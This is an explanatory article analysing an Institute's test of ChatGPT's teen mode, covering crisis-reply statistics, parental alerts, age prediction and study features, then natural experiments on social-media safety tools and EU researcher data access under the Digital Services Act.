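Clinicians judged much of the crisis advice sound, and in some areas better than before. In an eating-disorder conversation, ChatGPT refused to name a minimum number of calories and repeatedly told the teenager to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician. But the shorter replies were harder to read, with the reading level rising from about eighth grade to tenth grade. ChatGPT also rarely asked whether the teenager was safe. Nearly every crisis reply contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards.

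ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in the Institute's main set of prompts, both before and after the launch. This is evidence that the protection works, but not that the new mode improved it.

The Institute requires a product to pass 95% of clear crisis cases, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania. On suicide and self-harm, it gave some resource in 88% of replies in both periods. A chatbot could pass such a test by adding a helpline number to every reply, so false alarms matter too. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none of them called for one.

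### Is the fall in hotline mentions more than chance?

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on two days, so some of the fall from 33% to 23% could be luck. How much luck could explain depends on the number of replies. If each period has *n* independent replies, the 95% interval for the change is

−0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67/*n* + 0.23 × 0.77/*n*).

| Independent replies per period | 95% interval for the change |
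|---|---|
| 100 | Fall of 22 points to rise of 2 |
| 201 | Fall of 19 points to fall of 1 |
| 400 | Fall of 16 points to fall of 4 |

A fall of this size could easily be chance with 100 replies in each period, but almost certainly isn't with 400. It becomes statistically significant at about 153. The full set of 4,000 prompts covers everything from homework to friendship, but the sample size for this comparison is 201, so the result is only just significant.

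The testers used the same prompts both times, so the evidence is stronger than that interval suggests. About 66 of the 201 replies named a hotline before the launch and 46 did afterwards, so 20 more prompts lost a hotline than gained one. The usual test for matched pairs uses only the prompts whose result changed, and divides this difference by the square root of their number. The result would be insignificant only if more than 104 prompts had changed, which is practically impossible because most of the suicide prompts got a hotline both times.

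ChatGPT's replies to these prompts therefore probably changed. It is much less certain that it would name hotlines less often on other mental-health topics, because the change varied greatly between topics.

| Topic | Replies naming a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Other mood problems | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
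| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

The average change across these seven topics is a fall of 17 points. But if they were a random sample of topics, the 95% interval would run from a fall of 51 points to a rise of 17. Some of the percentages may also come from very few prompts, since 25% could be one reply in four. Parents could reach opposite conclusions about the launch from the same table, depending on whether they were worried about drugs or depression.

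### Did the new mode cause the change?

The Institute tested in two successive periods and acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the teen mode from that of any change in the underlying model between July and late September. Such a change is plausible because OpenAI published the safety card for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

One of the Institute's results makes a complete model change a less likely explanation. The Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar topics in both periods, and most of the replies were functionally identical. When a tester wrote that friends had complained about how much she talked to ChatGPT, ChatGPT answered "You don't have to stop talking to me" both times. A new model would rarely produce the same sentences. The cause was more likely something that acts mainly on mental-health conversations, such as a new instruction,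 a different classifier or a router that sends them elsewhere. Any of these could be part of ChatGPT for Teens, but OpenAI could also have made such a change for adults in the same weeks.

A comparison group would have helped distinguish these possibilities. The testers could have sent the 201 prompts from adult accounts before and after the launch. If hotline mentions had fallen by 8 points for adults too, the teen mode could account for only 2 of the 10 points. This subtraction is called difference-in-differences. After the launch, the Institute did run accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but it used them to study age prediction.

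The features also didn't all arrive on 18 August. Eating-disorder alerts went live on 10 September, and some other features came more than four weeks after the announcement, so "after launch" covers several versions of the product. The baseline was changing too. OpenAI expanded parental alerts on 13 July, the day testing began, according to an update to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

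At least one test account seems to have been part of one of OpenAI's own experiments. Midway through a conversation in which a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, ChatGPT said that the user was giving feedback on a new version and asked which of two replies was better. Other test accounts may have been in similar experiments with no visible sign.

The testers also left ChatGPT's memory on, so earlier conversations could influence later replies. One account for a 13-year-old received 990 prompts about 13 clinical conditions before the launch, and a separate account received 450 prompts afterwards. Part of the difference between the periods might come from the two accounts' histories, which were very unusual for children. Spreading the prompts over many accounts, in random order, would reduce this problem.

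### OpenAI's data on hotlines

OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data show more hotline resources appearing for under-18 users during the period studied. This seems to contradict the fall from 33% to 23%, but both could be accurate.

It is unclear from Fried's report whether OpenAI meant the number of hotline displays or the share of crisis conversations that included one. The number could rise even if replies did not improve. For example, OpenAI's age-prediction system could have moved more accounts into the under-18 group, and more teenagers may use ChatGPT once school starts. If 100,000 teenagers had a crisis conversation before the launch and 160,000 did afterwards, and the share who saw a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, the number who saw one would still rise from 33,000 to 36,800.

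OpenAI may also have counted helpline boxes that appear beside the conversation, while the Institute scored what ChatGPT's response named.

The Institute's data can't settle the matter either, because they don't show how often real teenagers raise each topic. If half of real crisis conversations concerned substance use, 30% suicide or self-harm and 20% depression, the Institute's rates would imply that hotline mentions rose from 41% to 53%. If more of them concerned depression and fewer concerned substance use, the same rates would imply that hotline mentions fell.

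OpenAI could resolve the disagreement by publishing the share of warranted cases in which under-18 users saw a hotline, for each topic and period, using the same definition of "warranted" throughout. It has not published a rate or the size of the increase. For now, the Institute's finding is better evidence because it includes a denominator and a method that others can criticise, but it covers a fixed set of prompts, not teenagers' experience in general.

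### Why new accounts produced no parental alerts

A parent who links an account to a teenager's can receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious risk. News reports gave different counts of the alerts testers received because the Institute ran three separate tests.

| Test | Prompts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One linked account before launch | 990, of which 541 warranted a crisis resource | 2 |
| One linked account after launch | 450, of which 251 warranted a crisis resource | 2 |
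| More than a dozen new linked accounts | Conversations of up to an hour, all with explicit disclosures | 0 |

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) also covers the new accounts, but its headline uses only the middle row. That makes the alerts seem too rare, even though a parent who got 251 emails about one child in a month would soon ignore them. Timing is a more useful measure. The two alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. Both alerts after the launch arrived within an hour, OpenAI's stated target.

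The result on new accounts is more worrying. The testers played four teenagers in crisis. One, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, asked for a plan to end her life. Each conversation ran for a fixed time, from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

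OpenAI responded that the testers had not waited long enough. A spokesman told NPR that activating the link between two accounts takes several hours (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The Institute then checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI specified and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, said several of the accounts linked for longer had still produced no alerts.

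Neither side has published how many accounts had an active link, and the number matters. If *k* accounts were active and none produced an alert, the highest alert rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

This is 21% for 13 accounts and 45% for five. So even if OpenAI is right about most of the accounts, a few active ones are enough to show that alerts were unreliable for a first disclosure. OpenAI could settle how many were active by using its logs to list when each link became active.

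OpenAI's reply is a stronger objection to the Institute's explanation. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but their links had probably also been in place for a long time, and this test can't show which mattered. Some of the Institute's own dates also don't fit the theory that alerts depend on a long history. One alert came three hours after an account's first crisis-level message. Another followed a conversation on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so that account had at most a few days of history unless it was created before the round. A delay in activating the link explains these cases better than a need for weeks of sensitive conversations.

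Human review is another possible reason that no alert arrived. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that trained reviewers evaluate serious self-harm and eating-disorder concerns before an alert goes out. The classifier may have missed the new accounts' messages, or it may have flagged them and a reviewer decided against an alert. Parents would receive no alert in either case, but OpenAI would need to fix the classifier in the first and the review process in the second.

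The same help page now warns that alerts may take up to a few hours to become available after linking. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, said that linking enabled alerts by default and mentioned no delay. A parent who linked accounts because a child seemed to be in danger that evening would, like the testers, have seen a linked account but had no working alert.

Even reliable alerts would reach only families who had linked their accounts. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had done so and how often the system missed a crisis. OpenAI has not published either figure. If 10% of teenagers had a linked parent and the system caught half of their crises, alerts would reach parents in about 5% of all crises.

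### Teenagers who register as adults

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the new mode will turn on automatically for anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or who its system estimates is under 18. The Institute tested the estimate on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts about middle-school homework, locker combinations, starting puberty and needing a parent to drive them places, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen mode.

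OpenAI told Fried that its system deliberately relies on several signals, does not simply accept an age a user states in conversation, and can take up to two weeks. During that time, it said, users get some added content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The Institute saw no change in safeguards.

OpenAI's delay could explain the result, since the test lasted only half as long as the system may need. A 15-day repeat would have been much more informative. But the public had little way of knowing about the delay. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, warns that predictions are "not perfect" but gives no time limit. Fowler (2026), writing for the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, objects that seven days is a long time for a child to use the adult version. This criticism holds even if OpenAI's system works as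 designed.

Test accounts are a particularly poor way to measure age prediction. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active and how usage changes over time. A new test account has little of this history. The system might recognise most teenagers who have used ChatGPT for a year and still miss every account in a one-week test. To estimate the share it misses, researchers would need many established accounts whose owners' ages they had verified independently.

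OpenAI has a reason to be cautious about stated ages. Parents type questions on behalf of their children, teachers paste in pupils' work, and a rule that put anyone who wrote "I am 13" into the teen mode would misclassify some of them. An adult placed there by mistake may have to submit a selfie or an identity document to get out. Whether fewer such mistakes justify the two weeks is a value judgement that the test couldn't settle.

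### When a feature works as described and still fails

Study Hours let a parent choose times when a teenager's new chats start in Study Mode, which gives hints and questions instead of answers. The Institute found that a teenager could delete the tag "@study" from a message and get ordinary ChatGPT, which completed every assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI told Fried that it had made the tag removable on purpose, choosing flexibility after consulting education experts and teenagers.

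OpenAI described Study Mode as "on by default" during these hours in its announcement, and now states on its help page that the teenager can still use ChatGPT. The feature works as described, but the test showed parents how weak the default was, and the name "Study Hours" could easily suggest something stricter.

Homework reminders are a clearer example of a feature that usually appears when it should but doesn't achieve its purpose. OpenAI said the reminders would recognise when a teenager was trying to take a shortcut and redirect them to Study Mode. The Institute gave each of two accounts 40 assignments with Study Mode off. A reminder appeared in 91% of cases, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. Measuring only how often the reminder appeared would make the feature look successful.

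Quiet Hours are different because OpenAI says they block access to ChatGPT during the scheduled time. The testers got around the block by changing the device's time zone. One successful attempt is enough to prove that the feature malfunctioned.

Test accounts work best for faults like this. A tester who can escape a restriction every time doesn't need a large sample, and other people can repeat the steps in minutes. Rates are harder to measure because they depend on which prompts the testers choose and how often real users send similar ones.

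### Simulated and real teenagers

Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a weaker version of ChatGPT to see what happens. Test accounts avoid this problem and let researchers decide in advance what the right response would be. The Institute could mark a message as a crisis before sending it to ChatGPT, while OpenAI has to infer a crisis from the text of millions of conversations.

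The drawback is that the testers wrote the messages themselves, and their disclosures were explicit from the first few exchanges. Many real teenagers would hint, joke or change the subject, so real alerts could be even less reliable than those in the test. But a real user may also have months of ordinary conversations on the account, which might help OpenAI's systems detect a change. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

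The testers worked from the San Francisco Bay Area and did not try voice mode or group chats. They also did not calculate how often their raters agreed. This matters little for hotline mentions, which are easy to count, but more for judging whether a reply sounded like a friend.

The test could not measure harm because nobody in it was in danger. The new mode named fewer hotlines and more often advised the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. That change may be good for some teenagers, since a parent can drive them to a hospital, but it could be terrible for someone like the Institute's 14-year-old character, whose father was abusive. Fictional characters can't act on advice, so the results can't show which kind leads more people to get help.

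### Audits of safety tools on social media

The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* describes a much broader audit, in which researchers used test accounts to check 86 child-safety tools that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube advertise. They asked whether each tool worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. They judged that 51 tools (59%) failed.

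On Snapchat, for example, adult accounts could find and message teenage accounts without restriction. TikTok suggested searches such as "how to pretend to eat your food" to a teenage account that had searched for eating-disorder content. Testers don't need statistics to interpret the Snapchat result, because a working restriction would have stopped the message.

An earlier audit, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), covered only Instagram. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, worked on it with academics and child-safety groups. They tested 47 tools and found that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and eight worked fully. Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts and how its tools work.

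The failure rates of the two audits, 64% and 59%, are similar, but they don't show whether the tools improved between 2025 and 2026. The later audit covered three more platforms and may have used different criteria for failure. A fair comparison would repeat the same tests on the same Instagram tools.

The later audit counts a tool that works perfectly but is "buried" deep in a settings menu as a failure, along with one that does nothing. Including buried tools is reasonable, since Meta's internal figures showed that several optional safety tools on Instagram had adoption rates below 1%. But a company can fix a buried tool by turning it on by default, while a broken one needs repair first, and a single failure rate doesn't show how many tools need each kind of fix.

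Both audits give every tool the same weight. If a platform fixed ten minor reminders but still let strangers message children, its score would improve greatly, but its young users might be hardly any safer. The audits are therefore most useful as lists of specific faults that companies can fix and other researchers can retest.

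## When can researchers use a staged rollout as an experiment?

Researchers can sometimes use a staged rollout to learn how a safety feature affects real people, which test accounts can't show. If a company launches a feature in one country in March and in another in June, researchers can use people in the second country as a comparison group for those three months. A study that uses a change like this, which the researchers did not control, is a natural experiment.

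### The calculation and what it needs

Suppose a chatbot company releases a crisis prompt in Ireland in March and in Denmark in June. Researchers count hospital visits for self-harm per 100,000 teenagers in the three months before March and the three months after. These numbers are invented:

| | Before March | March to May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland (has the prompt from March) | 40 | 38 | −2 |
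| Denmark (no prompt until June) | 30 | 33 | +3 |

Looking only at Ireland, the prompt seems to have prevented two visits. Looking only at March to May, Ireland has five more visits than Denmark, as if the prompt had done harm. Difference-in-differences uses all four numbers:

effect = (*I*₁ − *I*₀) − (*D*₁ − *D*₀) = (38 − 40) − (33 − 30) = −5,

where *I* and *D* are the Irish and Danish rates, 0 means before the launch and 1 means after it. Visits rose by three in Denmark without the prompt, so Ireland would presumably have gone from 40 to 43. It had 38.

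This estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption, which says that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the prompt, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe what would have happened in Ireland without the prompt, so they usually check whether the two countries moved together in earlier years. The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of visits or the same percentage. Denmark's rise of three visits was also a rise of 10%. A 10% rise would have taken Ireland to 44, and the estimated effect would be −6.

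Researchers also need the true release schedule. If half of Danish accounts quietly got the prompt in April, the Danish figures would already include some of its effect, and the estimate would be too small. Researchers need the same outcome measured the same way in both countries and both periods. Nothing else that affects the outcome can change in only one of the countries. An Irish helpline that opened in March could produce the same −5 on its own.

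### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

One well-known study met nearly all of these conditions. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) estimated how Facebook affected students as it spread across American colleges. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004, opened to other colleges in stages and admitted the general public in September 2006. Students needed a college email address to join, so the launch date at each college clearly marked when its students gained access.

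The schedule was public because Facebook's front page listed the colleges that had just received access. Braghieri and colleagues took the dates for the first 100 colleges from earlier research and reconstructed 675 more from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive saved the front page about every day and a half, so most of the dates should be right to within two days.

The outcome data came from a health survey unrelated to Facebook. The American College Health Association asked students the same questions about depression, anxiety and other problems from 2000 to 2008, and the study used more than 430,000 responses. The association added each college's Facebook launch semester to the data and removed anything that could identify the college.

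With many colleges and many dates, the subtraction becomes a regression:

*Y* = α_*g* + δ_*t* + β × Facebook_*gt* + controls + error.

*Y* is a student's score on an index of poor mental health. The term α_*g* accounts for lasting differences between groups of colleges that got Facebook at different times, and δ_*t* accounts for anything that affected all students in a given survey wave, such as a recession. Facebook_*gt* is 1 if the college had Facebook by that wave and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of having Facebook at the college on the student's score.

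Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

Facebook did not choose colleges at random. It launched earlier at selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health. This initial difference does not bias the comparison if mental health would have followed parallel trends without Facebook, so Braghieri and colleagues checked for differences in trends before the launches and allowed each group of colleges its own linear trend. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey wave, who had different lengths of exposure to Facebook.

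The regression partly compares colleges that have just received Facebook with colleges that already had it. If the harm grows with exposure, as the study found, it is still growing at the early colleges, which distorts the comparison. The result held up with newer estimators designed to avoid this problem.

This is strong evidence about early Facebook, although students reported their own symptoms and only about 37% of those invited responded. It is much weaker evidence about today's social media. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a blog commentary, points out that the site then had no content feed or general photo sharing.

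Nearly all students joined, which also helped. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates. The survey had no question about Facebook use, so an effect limited to 1% of students would have been too small to detect in the college averages.

### Why studies of Community Notes disagree

Community Notes, a fact-checking feature on X, is closer to a safety feature. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note if enough people with differing views rate it helpful. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that scores them, and the launch dates are also public. Notes became visible to everyone in the United States on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December.

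Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) applied difference-in-differences to the American launch of Community Notes in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* They compared misleading posts whose notes were rated helpful with posts that someone had called misleading but whose notes never reached that rating. After the launch, the first group's retweets fell by 35.5% relative to the second.

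Chuai and colleagues cast doubt on this apparent success with a placebo test, which applies the same method where there should be no effect. They replaced the misleading posts with posts that users had marked as accurate, on which X displayed no note. Retweets of these posts fell by 39.5%, so something other than the notes had evidently changed. They suggest broader changes on the platform, and an obvious candidate is Elon Musk's purchase of the company three weeks after the launch.

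A direct comparison of misleading posts with accurate ones showed no significant effect of the notes on retweets. But the standard error implies a 95% interval from a 41% fall to a 17% rise, so the notes could still have had a useful effect that this method was too imprecise to detect.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied individual posts instead of the launch. They tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023, recording views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes. X eventually displayed a note on 6,757 of them.

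For each of these, Slaughter and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts that never got a note:

*Ŷ* = Σ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ.

The researchers chose the weights *w*ⱼ so that the weighted average closely followed the noted post until the note appeared. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after that point. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour early, and found no effect during that hour.

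After a note appeared, posts received 46.1% fewer reposts than they would have without it. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6%, with the average post receiving 1,975 reposts instead of 2,234. These percentages imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. Notes that appeared within 12 hours reduced lifetime reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours reduced them by 0.1%.

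X had also run its own A/B test, which Slaughter and colleagues cite.

| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X's A/B test | Whether an individual user likes or reposts a misleading post | 25% to 34% less often |
| Slaughter and colleagues | Reposts after the note appears | 46.1% fewer |
| Slaughter and colleagues | Reposts over the post's whole life | 11.6% fewer |
| Chuai and colleagues | Change in retweets at launch, compared with accurate posts | No clear effect |

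These results are compatible. X's test measured individual decisions to repost, but when one person doesn't repost, their followers are also less likely to see the post and repost it, so total reposts can fall further than the individual rate. The lifetime figure is smaller because it includes activity from before the note. An 11.6% fall is well inside the launch study's interval. A later study led by Chuai measured reposts after notes appeared and found monthly falls of 46% to 55%, close to Slaughter and colleagues' estimate.

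The post-level evidence is better, but news that convinces raters a post is false could also convince readers to stop sharing it at about the same time. Slaughter and colleagues got similar results when they limited the comparison posts to those whose notes had nearly qualified, so such news is less likely to explain the whole effect.

A drop in reposts doesn't mean that people are better informed or that authors are more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared authors' posts in the four weeks before and after a correction. It gave uncorrected authors a pretend correction date, using the same delay as a matched corrected post. It found no detectable improvement.

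### When the comparison group changes

Even a randomised experiment can be hard to interpret if the company changes the product halfway through, as happened in a study of the 2020 American election that academics ran with Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed in reverse chronological order, while the control group kept the usual algorithm. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), the chronological feed did not significantly change polarisation or political knowledge.

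The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In early November, Meta began introducing 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that the control group's feed therefore contained unusually little misinformation. Using a different Meta dataset, they estimated that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views between 3 November and early March.

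The original authors stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their paper had warned a different algorithm might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

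The emergency measures probably explain some, but not all, of the algorithmic feed's apparent advantage. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59, a gap of 41%. The emergency measures covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% on those days and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 68 units, a gap of 32%. If the 24% cut applied throughout the experiment, the gap would be 22%. Both estimates are rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election falsehoods could have affected their estimate.

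They weaken the finding on attitudes less. The control feed contained less untrustworthy content, so the two groups' exposure differed more, which should have made any effect of that content on people's views easier to detect.

The same measures had the opposite effect on a newer study from the project. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut participants' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu objects that Meta had already cleaned up everyone's feed. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Because there was so little left to remove, the null result is weaker evidence of what would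 happen on an ordinary feed.

Bagchi and colleagues note that the academics had registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not register significant changes to their algorithms. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. An outsider who uses a staged rollout as an experiment has the same problem, and usually has no contact inside the company who could tell them if something else changed that week.

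### Experiments that need no permission

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling the change themselves. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a 10-day experiment of this kind on X, run with 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign without the company's help.

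Participants installed a browser extension. Each time they loaded their feed, X sent 35 posts, and the extension intercepted them before they appeared on the page. The researchers' server picked out the political posts, and a language model identified those that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The server then moved these posts up or down, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group, and returned the new order to the browser. Reordering the posts affected how participants felt about the opposing party.

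*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit that could add posts as well as reorder them. Of 17,095 people who installed it, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Such losses can bias the result if one version of the feed annoys people more than another. The method also misses people who use these platforms only on their phones, since the extension works in a desktop browser.

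*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used a setting X already offered, which let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid 4,965 people to use a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. Studies that take away a safety feature may similarly underestimate its effect, because users may keep habits they formed while they had it.

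These methods only partly work for chatbots. An extension can reorder the posts in a feed, but a chatbot usually gives one reply, and the safeguards that shaped it run on the company's servers. An extension could hide or add a helpline box, but it could not switch off a router, change a classifier's threshold or bring back last month's model. Participants would also have to let researchers process their private conversations, which people in crisis may be least willing to do.

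Sample size is another obstacle. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a group as large as the 9,386 people who kept Stray and colleagues' extension installed would include about 14 such users a week.

Optional settings are more promising because researchers can randomly invite people to use them. For example, they could invite a random half of several thousand families to link their ChatGPT accounts and later survey everyone. Suppose the invitation raised the share of linked families from 10% to 60%, and teenagers in the invited half were 2 percentage points more likely to have received help. The estimated effect of linking would then be 2/0.5, or 4 percentage points, provided that the invitation helped only by getting families to link. This wouldn't work for a crisis classifier or a safety router, because users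 can't choose whether to have one.

### What is missing for AI products

To repeat the Facebook college study with a chatbot's safety feature, a researcher would first need the rollout schedule. Facebook published its schedule on its front page because it wanted students to know that it had arrived. An AI company has no such reason to announce which accounts received a new classifier and when. A useful schedule would give the date of each step, the countries and account types included, the share of accounts that received the feature, and how the company chose them. It would also list other changes to the model and safeguards during the same weeks.

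Even with a perfect rollout schedule, researchers would struggle to detect a feature's effect on outcomes. Many countries have hospital records, but a chatbot feature reaches only some of the people in them. Suppose 5% of self-harm visits follow a conversation in which a crisis prompt would appear, and the prompt prevents one in ten of those visits. Total self-harm visits would fall by 0.5%. Even if chance were the only source of variation, researchers would need about 1.25 million visits in each country and each period for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Ireland and Denmark together have only about 11 million people, so each would have far fewer visits than that.

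Outcomes measured in the conversations would be far better at detecting a safety feature's effect, but only the company has them. X can publish the data behind Community Notes because the posts are already public. A chatbot company can't publish people's conversations about suicide, but it could publish weekly totals for each country, such as how many users showed signs of crisis and how many of them got an undesired reply. Researchers could then compare countries before and after a launch. They would also need to know when the company updated the classifier that produced those totals, since an update in only one country could look like an effect of the safety feature.

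## Who has a right to see the results of platform experiments?

In most of the world, a company that tests a safety feature on its users has no duty to show anyone the results. The main exception is the European Union, whose Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission has designated as having about 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population. The Commission can fine the companies that run these services up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

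### What regulators and researchers can request

The DSA requires designated companies to identify and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. These risks include harm to minors and serious harm to people's mental well-being, so a test of a crisis prompt or a teen setting is direct evidence of whether a company is complying.

Article 40(1) lets the Commission, or the national regulator responsible for a company, demand the data it needs to check compliance. Under Article 40(3), either can also require the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. A regulator could ask Instagram, for example, which metrics it used to test a block on messages from strangers, how large the groups were, and how many teenagers the block failed to cover. But regulators may use the answers only to monitor compliance and must take account of trade secrets, so the public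 might never learn the results.

Article 40(4) gives a similar right to vetted researchers, whom a regulator has approved to request non-public data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must study systemic risks in the EU or assess what companies do about them. These conditions exclude parents and journalists working alone, but academics outside the EU can apply.

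The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of data that researchers can request. The examples include individual users' exposure to content, changelogs of moderation systems, and data on tests of new features before deployment, "including the results of A/B tests".

That phrase appears in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding, and it mentions only tests before deployment. A company would have a weak argument that the phrase excludes a holdback group, which exists only after general release, because the same recital describes its list as "current examples" that are expected to change.

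A request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. The second regulator makes the decision in both cases.
2. That regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to send the company a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
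3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
4. The regulator has 15 days to decide on the changes. The company can ask for mediation, but the outcome doesn't bind the regulator.
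5. The company sends the data to the researcher or lets the researcher analyse them in a secure environment that keeps the data in place.

Under the regulation's exception for trade secrets, commercial considerations are a reason to change how a researcher gets access, but they do not automatically justify refusing it. Suppose a researcher asks how often a safety router diverts harmless messages, and the company objects that publishing the router's threshold would help people evade it. The regulator could then let the researcher compute that rate in a secure environment and publish it without the threshold.

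The exception for data that don't exist is a bigger obstacle, because Article 40 doesn't let researchers make a company run a test. A vetted researcher could have asked for Meta's adoption figures for Take a Break, but not for the effect of turning it on by default for teenagers, because Meta's leaders had not allowed that test.

### What researchers have received so far

The EU's procedure for vetted researchers to request platform data opened in late October 2025. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had surveyed prospective applicants the month before, because it oversees 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next* reports that 103 researchers planned 602 applications within a year. At a steady pace, they would have submitted about 335 by 19 May 2026, but regulators across the EU had received 49, according to the European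 Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

In May, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). That was still the case in mid-September, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. In his notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, he wrote of the applications for non-public data, "None have been approved yet."

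One refusal is public because the applicants wrote about it. On the day the portal opened, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities applied for data to study paid political content on TikTok. Their request included non-public data on reported posts and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. It was refused on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don’t succeed* that the applicants failed five of seven criteria, including proof that they were independent and could keep the data secure.

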